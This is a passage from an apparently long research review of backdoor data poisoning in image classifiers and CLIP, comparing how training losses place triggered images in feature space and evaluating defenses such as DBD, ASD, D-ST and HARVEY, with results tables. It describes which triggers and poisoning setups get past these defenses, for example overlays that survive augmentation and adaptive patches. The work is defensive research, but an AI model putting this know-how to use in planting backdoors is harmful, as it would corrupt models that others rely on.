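When the training data was poisoned, adding the self-supervised loss hardly weakened the three attacks that changed the captions. Detecting the trigger still lowers the caption loss, since nothing else in those images predicts "banana". Once the training data is clean, detecting the trigger no longer helps, and the self-supervised loss can move triggered images back towards images with similar content. Used alone, the self-supervised loss also lowered clean accuracy from about 19% to between 11% and 13%, because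 nothing kept images and captions aligned.

The label-consistent column is relevant to the puzzle from SimCLR. Here, Bansal and colleagues added a patch of 16 by 16 pixels only to pictures whose captions already mentioned bananas. The added loss still cut the ASR from 83.58% to 0.01%, so such an attack can fail without a perturbation that scatters the poisoned samples. The patch covers about 0.5% of the image, close to the 0.4% that the square covers on CIFAR-10, which makes the explanation by size more plausible.

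The contrast with BadNets also fits the idea that the trigger's companions decide the grouping. When a picture of a banana has a correct caption, the banana already predicts the caption. Detecting the patch then helps the encoder little, and weak training pressure to ignore it may be enough to make the encoder do so. When the captions are false, only the patch helps predict them.

A later study gives reason to doubt the 0.01%. In *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-training Objective*, Verma, Bhatt and colleagues (2023) also ran a label-consistent attack on a model trained with both losses. Cleaning that model to an ASR of at most 5% reduced its accuracy by 16%. If the attack had failed from the start, the model would have met that threshold without losing accuracy. Whether the attack works may therefore depend on details such as the patch, the augmentation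 or the weight of each loss.

#### How the original loss affects removal

Verma and colleagues mainly asked whether a backdoor is harder to remove when the poisoned model has already trained with a self-supervised loss. They placed a patch of random noise on 0.05% of the images and changed the captions of those images to "banana". They trained one model with only the image-caption loss and another with the self-supervised loss added, and picked versions with similar accuracy. Both models had an attack success rate (ASR) above 99%. They then fine-tuned the models on 100,000 clean pairs with both losses, following the CleanCLIP procedure, and recorded the best accuracy among versions with an ASR of at most 5%.

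| Training pairs | Original loss | Accuracy before cleaning | Accuracy after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | captions | 16.00% | 16.49% |
| 3 million | captions and self-supervised | 17.04% | 14.16% |
| 6 million | captions | 23.76% | 24.04% |
| 6 million | captions and self-supervised | 23.86% | 13.05% |

In the last row, the model lost 45% of its starting accuracy. The self-supervised loss made the backdoor more persistent. One plausible reason is that the second model had already learned to satisfy that loss with the backdoor in place, so fine-tuning with the same loss would do little to remove the backdoor. But the two models also used different batch sizes, and Verma and colleagues measured only accuracy and ASR here, so their result doesn't show whether triggered images lay in different places in the two feature spaces.

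Singh, Croce and Hein (2024), in *Perturb and Recover*, found that removal also depends on the trigger. They poisoned pretrained CLIP models and then applied CleanCLIP, which reduced the ASR from 99.2% to 14.2% when the trigger was a patch of random noise, but only from 99.8% to 62.3% when it was a patch of coloured stripes. Giving the self-supervised loss a much larger weight made little difference for the stripes. They suggest that the stripes survive this loss because they remain visible after augmentation.

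In support of this, they found that adding stripes to the augmentations let CleanCLIP remove a faint striped overlay but not overlaid text. A self-supervised loss therefore seems to group triggered images by their content again only if the augmentations resemble or destroy the trigger. The same condition decided whether CTRL worked on encoders trained without labels.

#### The neighbours of poisoned samples in CLIP

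In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) drew random batches of 1,024 training images and measured how far each image was from its $k$-th nearest neighbour. Poisoned images were much more isolated than clean ones. When they added more poisoned images to a batch, this distance fell sharply for poisoned images but barely changed for clean ones.

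Poisoned samples in CLIP are thus close to each other but far from most clean images. They look isolated in a random batch because the other members of their group are usually absent. This agrees with the cluster that Bansal and colleagues plotted. It also resolves an apparent conflict with Li and colleagues, who found that triggered images were packed unusually densely in a SimCLR encoder. The group looks dense when many of its members are present.

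Hanxun Huang and colleagues also tested a clean-label attack, the only evidence about captions when the trigger appears only on the target class. The last column below gives the probability that a random poisoned sample is more isolated than a random clean image, so 50% means no difference.

| Image encoder | Captions of the patched images | ASR | Poisoned sample more isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
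| ResNet-50 | changed to "banana" | 100.0% | 99.75% |
| ResNet-50 | already mentioned bananas | 95.0% | 96.75% |
| Vision transformer | changed to "banana" | 99.8% | 98.48% |
| Vision transformer | already mentioned bananas | 19.0% | 69.22% |

In the ResNet-50, patched bananas were almost as isolated as patched images of everything else. This is closer to the trigger cluster seen in training with labels than to the overlap Li and colleagues found without labels. It suggests that a text signal separates triggered images even when the trigger appears on images of the target class. However, a random batch rarely contains many bananas, so a patched banana could look isolated in a batch even if clean bananas surround it in the full dataset. Isolation scores for clean bananas would settle this, but the paper gives only an overall comparison with clean images.

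The vision transformer barely learned the clean-label attack, and the patched bananas stood out much less in that case. But isolation doesn't always reflect how well a network has learned the trigger. The same network's ASR for WaNet was only 12.2%, yet the poisoned samples were more isolated than clean images 98.45% of the time. Their false captions might have isolated them even though the backdoor hardly worked on test images.

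Attacks on CLIP show that a contrastive loss does not protect an encoder by itself. In *Better Safe than Sorry*, Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman report that poisoning 0.0001% of CLIP's training data can be enough to make it misclassify a chosen image, four orders of magnitude less than supervised models require. With a trigger, Bansal and colleagues reached an attack success rate of 95.26% using 75 poisoned pairs out of three million.

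### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies only the loss and then reports where triggered images of other classes lie in feature space. Chen and colleagues came close when they trained supervised and self-supervised networks on the same patched images, but they compared attack success rates, not the images' positions. Bansal and colleagues measured positions, but only in models first trained on captions.

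A decisive experiment would change only the loss and keep the trigger, poisoned set, network, augmentations, batch size and number of passes the same in every run. One run would use cross-entropy and another SimCLR's loss. A third, using a contrastive loss that also treats images with the same label as matches, would separate the effect of labels from the effect of comparing pairs.

The trigger should appear only on images of the target class. If it is spread over nine classes with false labels, the target label is the only thing it reliably appears with, so removing the labels again changes both the loss and what the trigger is paired with. The trigger should also survive augmentation, because otherwise a failure under SimCLR might only mean that the trigger rarely appeared in both views. Repeating the run with and without adversarial perturbations would also settle the puzzle about the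 label-consistent attack.

Researchers would add the trigger to new test images from the other nine classes, then count how many of each image's nearest neighbours are clean images of its source class, clean images of the target class, or triggered images from other source classes. If the target is "cat", the two simple accounts predict different neighbours for a truck image with the trigger.

| Loss | If only labels matter | If only companions matter |
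|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | triggered images of other classes | clean cats |
| SimCLR | clean trucks | clean cats |

The results so far suggest that neither column is fully right. Li and colleagues' comparison suggests that triggered images form their own cluster after cross-entropy training, while the successful attacks on unlabelled data suggest that they group with clean cats after SimCLR. If a controlled experiment found the same, the trigger's companions would determine which class it leads to, and the loss would determine whether triggered images mix with that class or stay apart.

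## How decoupled defenses work and what they achieve

If an encoder trained without labels puts stamped airplanes among clean airplanes, the label "cat" on a stamped airplane looks like an ordinary labelling mistake. Huang and colleagues built their decoupling-based backdoor defense (DBD) on existing methods for tolerating such mistakes. DBD trains an encoder without labels, uses it to find labels that look wrong, and then trains the whole network without those labels. The defender must control training but needs no images known to be clean.

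### The three stages of DBD

In the first stage, SimCLR trains the encoder on all the images with their labels removed, so that the false labels don't shape its features. This stage lasts 100 passes through the data, compared with 1,000 for the t-SNE plots, because high accuracy isn't needed until the last stage.

The second stage freezes the encoder and fits a head to all the labels, including the false ones, for ten passes. The aim is a head that fits correct labels well and false ones badly. Ordinary cross-entropy works against this, because it pulls hardest on the images whose labels fit worst. DBD therefore uses symmetric cross-entropy, which adds a term with the prediction and the label swapped. Let $p_k$ be the predicted probability of class $k$, and let $q_k$ be 1 for the labelled class $y$ and 0 for the others. The loss for one image is

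$$\ell = -a\sum_k q_k\log p_k - b\sum_k p_k\log q_k = -a\log p_y + bA(1-p_y).$$

The second sum contains the logarithm of zero, which the method replaces with a negative constant, $-A$. DBD sets $a$ to 0.1 and $b$ to 1.

Symmetric cross-entropy raises the score of the labelled class with a force of $(1-p_y)(a+bAp_y)$, compared with $1-p_y$ for ordinary cross-entropy. Suppose $A$ is 4, and the head gives a cat probability of 1% to a stamped airplane labelled "cat" and 50% to a clean cat it hasn't fully learned. With ordinary cross-entropy, the force is 0.99 for the stamped airplane and 0.50 for the clean cat. With symmetric cross-entropy, the forces are 0.14 and 1.05, so the clean cat has far more influence on the head.

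DBD then ranks all the training images by this loss and keeps the labels of the half with the lowest loss. On CIFAR-10, the 25,000 images whose labels it kept included 8 of the 2,500 poisoned samples in the BadNets attack, 6 in the Blended attack and 38 in the WaNet attack. A random half would have included about 1,250. Under BadNets, DBD also discarded about 22,500 correct labels along with 2,492 false ones.

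The third stage trains the encoder and head together with MixMatch, a method for learning from labelled and unlabelled images at once. Images in the doubtful half stay in the training set without their labels. For each of them, MixMatch averages the network's predictions over several altered views and sharpens the result into a guessed label $\bar q$. With the setting DBD uses, sharpening squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one. A prediction of 60% airplane, 30% bird and 10% cat becomes 78%, 20% and 2%. MixMatch also blends pairs of images and their labels. If $\mathcal{X}'$ and $\mathcal{U}'$ are the resulting labelled and unlabelled batches, the loss is

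$$L = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}'|}\sum_{(x,q)\in\mathcal{X}'} H(p_x,q) + \frac{\lambda}{K|\mathcal{U}'|}\sum_{(u,\bar q)\in\mathcal{U}'}\lVert p_u-\bar q\rVert_2^2,$$

where $H$ is cross-entropy, $p_x$ and $p_u$ are the predictions and $K$ is the number of classes. The weight $\lambda$ is 15 on CIFAR-10. This stage lasts 190 passes, and DBD ranks the images again after each one.

The guessed labels reinforce whatever the network already predicts. A stamped airplane gets the new label "airplane" if the network classifies it as an airplane, but it gets "cat" again if the network classifies it as a cat. The third stage therefore depends heavily on the encoder it starts from.

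### Main results

Huang and colleagues tested DBD on CIFAR-10 and on 30 classes of ImageNet with 38,939 training images. On the ImageNet subset, they had to strengthen WaNet's warp because the default was too weak for the attack to work.

| Dataset | Attack | Clean accuracy, no defense | Clean accuracy, DBD | ASR, no defense | ASR, DBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets | 94.92% | 92.41% | 100% | 0.96% |
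| CIFAR-10 | Blended | 94.14% | 92.18% | 98.25% | 1.73% |
| CIFAR-10 | WaNet | 94.29% | 91.20% | 98.64% | 0.39% |
| CIFAR-10 | Label-consistent | 94.90% | 89.67% | 99.33% | 0.01% |
| ImageNet subset | BadNets | 80.23% | 80.99% | 90.49% | 0.26% |
| ImageNet subset | Blended | 82.07% | 81.63% | 95.57% | 0.16% |
| ImageNet subset | WaNet | 80.98% | 82.05% | 96.22% | 0.33% |

Most of these success rates are no higher than ordinary mistakes would produce. The defense lowered accuracy somewhat on CIFAR-10. For the poison-label attacks, the loss was 2.0 to 3.1 points in Huang and colleagues' own results, although they describe it as under 2 points. On the ImageNet subset, accuracy hardly changed.

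Neural Cleanse, an older defense that reconstructs the trigger and trains the network to ignore it, kept more accuracy on CIFAR-10 than decoupling-based backdoor defense (DBD), but it also had clean versions of 5% of the training images. It reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of BadNets to 2.33% but left WaNet's at 98.52%. With DBD, the ASR stayed below 2% for all four attacks when SimCLR was replaced with MoCo v2 or BYOL, or when the symmetric loss was replaced with either of two other losses designed for wrong labels.

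### What the encoder and the filter contribute

Huang and colleagues removed or replaced parts of DBD to separate the effects of its stages. The table gives the range over the four attacks on CIFAR-10. The label-consistent attack uses a larger perturbation here than in the main results.

| Encoder | Later steps | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | filter and MixMatch | 81.9–93.7% | 98.4–100% |
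| SimCLR, frozen | head with ordinary cross-entropy | 80.3–82.3% | 5.2–12.2% |
| SimCLR, frozen | head with symmetric cross-entropy | 81.2–82.3% | 5.1–7.1% |
| SimCLR, frozen | head refined on the credible half | 77.4–78.9% | 1.4–5.9% |
| SimCLR | filter and MixMatch (full DBD) | 91.2–92.4% | 0.3–1.7% |

With a supervised encoder, the later stages achieved almost nothing. The head presumably fitted the false labels easily, because the encoder had already separated stamped images from clean ones. The poisoned samples then had low loss and passed the filter.

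The second row has no filter, so in these experiments the encoder accounts for most of the reduction, but the ASR is still above the 2% or so expected from ordinary mistakes. Refining the head on the credible half brought the ASR closer to that level but lowered accuracy by another three or four points.

Training the whole network again raised accuracy by about ten points over the frozen encoder. The ASR also fell, partly because a more accurate classifier makes fewer mistakes of every kind. The filter probably helps mainly by making this last stage safe, since training the encoder on all the false labels could make it learn the trigger. Training a SimCLR encoder further on all the labels would test this, but the ablation doesn't include that case.

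### Cleaning the data and training again

Wang and colleagues use the label-free encoder only to clean the dataset. They reject each image whose label disagrees with the vote of its neighbours. They restore a rejected image under the class its neighbours voted for if the vote's confidence reaches the 80th percentile of that among accepted images. They then discard the encoder and train a new classifier on the cleaned data, with a contrastive loss that pulls together images with the same label.

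Relabelling is essential. With 1,000 poisoned samples from a patch attack, filtering alone let 32 through, and the new classifier still had an ASR of 68.9%. Relabelling without filtering gave an ASR of 79.8%. Using both reduced it to 4.2%, with a clean accuracy of 92.37%. A few dozen stamped images with the target label can thus implant a backdoor if the training data has no correctly labelled stamped images, such as stamped airplanes labelled "airplane", to counteract them.

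The same mechanism may explain why DBD tolerated the 38 false labels it kept under WaNet. The thousands of other stamped images stayed in its training set, and labels guessed from their content would have had the same effect as relabelling them. The two defenses train their final classifiers differently, though, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Wang and colleagues ran DBD on the same attacks. They poisoned 1,000 images for the first three attacks in the table and 5,000 for WaNet. The last column shows the results when a score based on an image's average similarity to each class replaces the vote.

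| Attack | ASR, no defense | ASR, DBD | ASR, vote | ASR, similarity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint chessboard over the whole image | 99.9% | 0.7% | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| Patch | 98.4% | 1.5% | 4.2% | 4.9% |
| Blended patch | 99.9% | 1.4% | 4.2% | 2.5% |
| WaNet | 67.6% | 0.7% | 3.6% | 1.3% |

DBD had the lowest ASR in all four cases, and clean accuracy was between 91% and 93% for all three defenses. Wang and colleagues report an advantage for their own method only when the attacker poisons more images. Without an attack, all three defenses reduced accuracy from 94.45% to about 92%, because they also discard or change correct labels.

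### Splitting the data before training the encoder

DBD removes every label before training its encoder, even though most of them are correct. Chen, Wu and Wang, in *Effective Backdoor Defense by Exploiting Sensitivity of Poisoned Samples*, reverse the order to save some of them. Their defense, D-ST, starts by deliberately training a backdoored network on the poisoned labels for a few passes. It then rotates and shifts each image and measures how far its feature vector moves:

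$$\Delta(x) = \lVert f(x)-f(\tau(x))\rVert_2^2,$$

where $\tau$ is the alteration. Stamped images of many classes lie together in the backdoored network's feature space because of the trigger. Rotation disrupts the trigger, and the images move back towards their source classes. Clean images usually move less. D-ST thus uses the trigger cluster that labels create to decide which labels to trust.

It treats the 20% of images that move least as clean and the 5% that move most as poisoned. A new encoder then trains with a contrastive loss, which also pulls together images of the same class within the clean group. Finally, the head minimises

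$$L = -\frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c}\log p_y(x) + \frac{\lambda}{|D_p|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_p}\log p_y(x),$$

where $D_c$ is the clean group, $D_p$ is the poisoned group and $\lambda$ is 0.001. The second term makes the head unlearn the suspicious labels by lowering their probability. In seven attacks on CIFAR-10 at 10% poisoning, D-ST had an average ASR of 1.21% and an average clean accuracy of 91.66%.

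Weixin Chen and colleagues also combined two encoders with two ways of training the head, and the results make it harder to credit the encoder alone. The last column gives results first for the label-consistent attack, then for an attack that overlays a wave pattern on images of the target class.

| Encoder | Head | Patches, false labels | Overlays, false labels | Clean-label attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
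| SimCLR | all labels | 2.6–5.2% | 99.9–100% | 10.8% and 99.0% |
| SimCLR | with unlearning | 1.3–1.7% | 0% | 4.9% and 0% |
| Contrastive, with poisoned labels | all labels | 57.4–100% | 100% | 98.9% and 99.9% |
| Contrastive, with poisoned labels | with unlearning | 0–0.7% | 0% | 98.3% and 99.8% |

In the first row, the SimCLR encoder kept enough of the overlays for an ordinary head to link them to the target class. Huang and colleagues found an ASR of 12.19% for a similar combination with a Hello Kitty overlay. Chen and colleagues poisoned twice the share of images, which may explain part of the difference. In the last row, by contrast, unlearning in the head suppressed the backdoor when the labels were false, even though the encoder had trained on the poisoned labels. A low ASR for a complete defense therefore doesn't prove that its encoder ignored the trigger, and a high one doesn't prove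 that SimCLR formed a trigger cluster.

### Computing cost and a defense without the label-free stage

The label-free stage also requires a lot of computation. Huang and colleagues estimate how much computation each stage needs relative to standard supervised training. Gao, Bai and colleagues (2023) timed the stages on CIFAR-10 in *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*.

| Stage of DBD | Passes | Estimated relative cost | Measured time |
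|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 100 | 4 | 30,000 seconds |
| Head and filter | 10 | 0.6 | 80 seconds |
| MixMatch | 190 | 2 | 15,770 seconds |

If the estimates apply to each pass, DBD requires the equivalent of 786 ordinary passes, about four times a supervised run of 200 passes. The measured total is 12.7 hours. On an ImageNet subset, Gao and colleagues measured 62 hours, including 50 for SimCLR.

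ASD drops DBD's label-free stage but keeps its other two ideas, ranking by symmetric cross-entropy and training with MixMatch. It also needs ten images per class that the defender knows to be clean. At first, it uses only the labels of these images. Every five passes, it adds the labels of another ten images per class, choosing those with the lowest loss. After 60 passes, it uses the labels of the half of the whole dataset with the lowest loss, as DBD does.

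This ranking misses clean images that are hard to classify, because their loss is as high as the loss on poisoned samples. From pass 90, ASD therefore also trains a temporary copy of the network for one pass on all the images with their labels. The loss on poisoned samples drops quickly because the trigger is easy to learn, while the loss on hard clean images drops slowly. ASD moves the images with the smallest drop in loss into the labelled set and discards the copy. When Gao and colleagues used this step in DBD's third stage, the stage needed 25 passes instead of 190, and the network reached an accuracy above 91% with an ASR below 4%.

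ASD took 2.8 hours on CIFAR-10 and had an average ASR of 1.1% over six attacks. A defense can therefore prevent these backdoors without first training an encoder on unlabelled images, provided that it starts with images that are reliably clean. ASD still worked when three of its 100 starting images were poisoned, but with four, the ASR rose to 99.9% for the Blended attack and 98.9% for the label-consistent one. The clean images can come from another dataset. When ASD started with 100 ImageNet photographs and used an extra round of pre-training, the ASR stayed below 4% in four attacks.

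### Separating the trigger while keeping the labels

More recent defenses keep the labels and try to separate the trigger inside the network. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Trapping and Removing (TR), which adds a shallow branch from the input straight to the classifier, alongside the main network. Both train on all the labels. A trigger is simpler than the content of an image, so the shallow branch learns it first. After training, the defender removes the branch, which also removes the backdoor.

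In their feature plots, after one pass on data poisoned with BadNets, the poisoned samples formed a tight cluster in the features of the shallow branch but were scattered in those of the main branch, often near their source classes. Huang and colleagues observed the same scattering with SimCLR, but here the training used the false labels. This suggests that training on false labels need not produce a trigger cluster in an encoder if another part of the network already accounts for those labels.

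Without additional loss terms, the main branch eventually learns the backdoor too, so TR adds terms that push the features and predictions of the two branches apart. The average attack success rate over five attacks was 90.79% with only the ordinary classification loss and 0.48% with all the terms.

Zhu and colleagues also timed several defenses with a small network on CIFAR-10. Normal training took 1,052 seconds, TR 1,332, ASD 8,858 and DBD 13,691. CBD, which uses ideas from causal inference to keep the network from linking the trigger to the label, took 2,159. ESTI, a 2025 defense that also splits the dataset and needs 1% of it as clean images to start, took 5,309. It reduced the ASR of BadNets to 0.00% but left that of the Blended attack at 64.54%.

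### How DBD fares in other groups' tests

Each of these groups tested DBD against a defense of its own. The table gives average success rates over the attacks each group used.

| Tested by | Dataset | ASR, DBD | The group's own defense | ASR, own defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 1.1% | neighbour vote | 3.7% |
| Gao and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 17.0% | ASD | 1.1% |
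| Gao and colleagues | Traffic signs | 33.4% | ASD | 0.1% |
| Gao and colleagues | ImageNet subset | 18.4% | ASD | 0.3% |
| Weixin Chen and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 96.4% | D-ST | 1.2% |
| Weixin Chen and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 100.0% | D-ST | 0.1% |
| Zhu and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 70.9% | TR | 0.0% |

DBD tends either to stop an attack almost completely or to fail against it, which the averages don't show. In Gao and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, five of the six attacks had an ASR below 1% and the other had an ASR of 100%.

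The 96.4% from Chen and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the rest. It includes an ASR of 100% for BadNets, while the other three groups and Huang and colleagues all found less than 2% for that attack on CIFAR-10. The poisoning rate can't be the whole reason, since Zhu and colleagues also used 10% and measured 1.76%. Unfamiliarity with the method is also an unlikely reason, because Baoyuan Wu is an author of both the DBD and the D-ST papers. Chen and colleagues suggest that the symmetric loss failed to separate the poisoned samples in their runs.

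Newer defenses can also do much worse when other researchers test them. On CIFAR-100, Zhu and colleagues measured an average ASR of 55.0% for ASD and 33.3% for CBD, compared with 19.5% for V&B, an earlier defense of their own.

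## Whether decoupled training keeps the backdoor out

DBD trains on the poisoned images in every stage, so the encoder can learn the trigger in the first stage, even without labels. Even if it doesn't, the last stage trains the whole network again, and the network could learn the trigger from a few falsely labeled images that passed the filter. A defender can also use a pretrained encoder, but it may already contain a backdoor.

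### How the backdoor can return in the last stage

DBD unfreezes the encoder in its last stage, so the features can change to fit the remaining labels. A filter that catches 98% of 2,500 poisoned samples still misses 50. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that 50 poisoned samples in CIFAR-10, or 0.1% of the training set, can make a network assign more than 90% of triggered test images to the target class.

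DBD protects against this in two ways. First, the labels that MixMatch guesses for the filtered images outweigh the few false ones, as long as the network recognises the images' content. Second, DBD keeps only half of the labels, which is 25,000 on CIFAR-10. Even at 20% poisoning, 40,000 images are clean, so a good ranking can exclude every poisoned sample. Keeping 90% of the labels would mean keeping 45,000, of which at least 5,000 would be false. Huang and colleagues measured an ASR near zero for every share of labels they tried, but they warn that keeping too many can create the backdoor again.

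Both protections depend on what the network currently predicts. Suppose it gives a stamped airplane a 55% chance of being a cat and a 45% chance of being an airplane. Sharpening changes these to about 60% and 40%, and training moves the network's prediction towards those values. The loss on the false label falls, so the image is more likely to get that label back at the next ranking, which raises the cat probability further. If the image starts at 45% cat instead, the same steps lower the cat probability. This feedback would tend to leave either almost no poisoned samples in the labelled half or almost all of them, which could explain why DBD usually either stops an attack or fails completely.

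An attacker might not need a false label to pass the filter. If unlabelled triggered images look like the target class to the network, MixMatch assigns them the target label. Huang and colleagues mention a 2021 backdoor attack on semi-supervised training but exclude it because, by their account, the attacker must control more of the training than just the data. They did not test the last stage against poisoned samples designed for MixMatch.

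### The dispute over the poisoning rate

Huang and colleagues report that DBD still prevents the backdoor at 20% poisoning and keeps high accuracy. But when Wang and colleagues increased the number of images poisoned with a faint chessboard pattern, the attack success rate against DBD rose to nearly 100% and its clean accuracy fell. They blame DBD's repeated filtering. If one pass accepts some poisoned samples as clean, the network may learn the trigger from them and accept more in the next pass. Their own defense filters only once, and it still worked at 10% poisoning.

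The poisoning rate alone can't explain the disagreement. In Wang and colleagues' own tests, DBD stopped WaNet at 10% poisoning. At the same rate, it stopped BadNets in Zhu and colleagues' tests but failed in Weixin Chen and colleagues' tests.

A high poisoning rate need not defeat the defense. At 20% poisoning, 10,000 images with false cat labels outnumber the 5,000 real cats, but an encoder that groups images by content spreads them over nine source classes, with about 1,111 in each. Among the airplanes, 3,889 would keep correct labels, so 78% of a stamped airplane's neighbours would be labelled "airplane". The head would fit the false label badly and the filter would catch it. If the encoder instead gathers stamped images in a trigger cluster, nearly all of a stamped airplane's neighbours are labelled "cat", even at a much lower poisoning rate. The rate therefore matters less than how strongly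 the features respond to the trigger, although more poisoned samples give the encoder more chances to learn the trigger.

The chessboard pattern gives some support to Wang and colleagues' explanation. It changes every other pixel by 3 on a scale of 0 to 255. SimCLR's resizing and blurring average neighbouring pixels, which should erase most of the pattern. MixMatch normally only shifts and flips images, which leaves it intact. The encoder could therefore have learned the chessboard only in the last stage. Counting the poisoned samples in the labelled half after each pass would test this directly.

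Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, criticise DBD for always keeping a fixed share of the labels. They note that some clean images have losses similar to those of poisoned ones, so no fixed cut-off separates the two groups precisely. They also find that the reverse term of symmetric cross-entropy, $A(1-p_y)$, separates them more clearly than the full loss does. For a given network, however, using the reverse term alone would not change which labels DBD keeps, because both losses fall whenever $p_y$ rises and so rank the images in the same order. The choice does matter for a defense that cuts at a fixed loss value, as theirs does.

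Their defense, HARVEY, trains a strongly backdoored network and uses it to find the poisoned samples. In each round, it trains this network on the images flagged as poisoned and makes the network unlearn the rest. HARVEY then flags every image whose reverse loss is below $A/2$, which means the network gives the image's label a probability above 50%. It uses an earlier version of the network to recover clean images of the target class that the last version wrongly flags. Finally, it discards the images that are still flagged and trains a new network on the rest with ordinary cross-entropy.

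Zhao and Wressnegger tested six attacks, five of them at 10% poisoning. HARVEY kept the ASR below 2% against all six, while none of the four earlier defenses they compared, including DBD, resisted every attack. Under the Blended attack, HARVEY's final network classified the poisoned images by their original content, even though it was trained end to end on labels. The final network does not need label-free training to avoid the backdoor once the false labels are gone.

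Published results can't settle the dispute because researchers use such different poisoning rates. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defenses, finds that they often use arbitrary and typically low rates, which favours the defenses. It also calls for defenses that depend less on their settings.

### Attacks aimed at the encoder

Huang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about DBD. They gave this attacker the whole clean dataset and a substitute encoder trained on it. The attacker searched for a trigger that draws triggered images together in the substitute's feature space and moves them away from the centres of the clean classes. The trigger could cover the whole image and did not have to be inconspicuous. The attack's ASR was 99.70% without a defense and 1.02% with DBD.

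They suggest that the trigger fails because it is fitted to one encoder, while the defender trains another from a different random start. That is plausible, but it limits what the experiment establishes. The trigger was designed to form a cluster in an existing encoder, not to be learned by a new encoder from the poisoned samples. The search for it had no term to make it survive augmentation. The search also aimed for a cluster away from every class, so it didn't test entanglement with the target class. The experiment shows that one way of designing a trigger cluster doesn't transfer to DBD's encoder, but an attack made for self-supervised training could still succeed.

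Huang and colleagues exclude such attacks from their threat model because, they say, the attacks require control over parts of the training besides the data. This is true when attackers train the encoder themselves, but Saha and colleagues' patch attack only changes images. An attacker who supplies a dataset for DBD could therefore use the patch attack and stay within Huang and colleagues' threat model.

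Wang and colleagues tried an adaptive attack that aims for entanglement instead. Their attacker also had a substitute encoder, but searched for a patch that moves triggered images towards the mean of the target class. The table shows the results against their two methods of cleaning the dataset.

| Width of the patch | ASR, no defense | ASR, neighbour vote | ASR, similarity score |
|---|---|---|---|
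| 3 pixels | 96.1% | 9.1% | 7.1% |
| 7 pixels | 100% | 11.8% | 32.3% |
| 11 pixels | 99.9% | 33.4% | 37.9% |

They describe their defense as robust even here, but attacks using the largest patch, which covers about 12% of the image, still succeeded a third of the time. An attacker can apparently transfer some entanglement from one encoder to another. The experiment did not test DBD, whose last stage might have strengthened or weakened the effect.

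#### What the confidence test shows

Li and colleagues examined DBD with attacks designed for contrastive training. They reasoned that DBD's first two stages resemble the conditions under which their attacks already succeed, so they focused on the filter. They compared the classifier's confidence on poisoned samples with its confidence on clean images of the target class. The two distributions were similar, though confidence varied less among the poisoned samples, and they concluded that DBD would tend to be ineffective.

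This is good evidence that the filter can't pick out these poisoned samples. But they all belong to the target class and have correct labels, so a filter designed to detect wrong labels has little to detect. Li and colleagues also describe the last stage as removing images with low confidence, whereas DBD keeps those images but discards their labels, then retrains the whole network. They didn't run that retraining or report an ASR for the complete defense. Their test shows that the filter would probably miss a backdoor in the encoder, but not whether the backdoor would remain after the last stage.

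#### Results for the complete defense

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) supply the missing figure in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*. They ran the complete DBD against eleven attacks on CIFAR-10, including CTRL, the colour pattern designed for self-supervised training. They used a poisoning rate of 5% for most attacks and 50%, presumably of the target class's images, for the three clean-label attacks.

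| Attack | Trigger | Labels | ASR, no defense | ASR, DBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | patch | changed | 93.8% | 2.6% |
| Blended | faint overlay | changed | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| WaNet | smooth warp | changed | 96.9% | 2.6% |
| BPP | reduced range of colours | changed | 99.2% | 99.9% |
| IAB | different pattern for each image | changed | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| SSBA | faint pattern fitted to each image | changed | 97.3% | 2.4% |
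| CTRL | repeating colour pattern | correct | 95.9% | 57.8% |
| SIG | wave overlay | correct | 93.9% | 97.5% |
| Label-consistent | patch on perturbed images | correct | 98.4% | 98.3% |
| FLIP | none added to training images | changed | 99.2% | 1.6% |
| GCB | none added to training images | changed | 100.0% | 6.9% |

DBD kept the attack success rate below 7% for six attacks and left it above 97% for four. Only CTRL fell in between. The feedback between predictions and labels would produce this pattern. FLIP and GCB change only the labels of training images, so it makes sense that a defense against false labels works well against them.

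The result for CTRL confirms that a data-poisoning attack designed for self-supervised training can get through the complete defense. But SIG and the label-consistent attack, which were not designed for it, did even better. All three attacks leave the labels correct, so the filter has no basis for removing the poisoned images, and the last stage can learn the trigger from labelled images of the target class. The 57.8% therefore doesn't show that the backdoor entered through the encoder.

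Weixin Chen and colleagues' tests of a frozen SimCLR encoder help separate the two routes. The wave overlay still succeeded when they fitted a head to all the labels, so the encoder's features must have captured it in a form the head could use. The label-consistent attack mostly failed in the same test, and it probably needed the last stage to reach the 98.3% ASR that Xu and colleagues measured. The two groups used different settings, so measuring the ASR after each stage of a single run would be a better test.

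Two of these results conflict sharply with the original paper, in which DBD stopped both the label-consistent and the Blended attack. Xu and colleagues apparently poisoned twice as many images in the label-consistent attack, but both groups used a 5% poisoning rate for the Blended attack. A stronger overlay or different training settings could explain the different Blended results. The low attack success rates in the original paper can't be assumed to hold in other settings.

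### Borrowed encoders

A defender can avoid training an encoder on suspect data by using a pretrained one. Xu and colleagues' CLIP-Guided Defense (CGD) uses a public CLIP model to check each label. CLIP can classify an image without further training by comparing the image's vector with the vectors of the class names.

CGD first trains an ordinary network on the suspect data. It then computes two scores for an image $x$ with label $y$:

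$$S_{\text{CLIP}} = -\log p_{\text{CLIP}}(y\mid x), \qquad S_{\text{model}} = -\log p_{\text{model}}(y\mid x).$$

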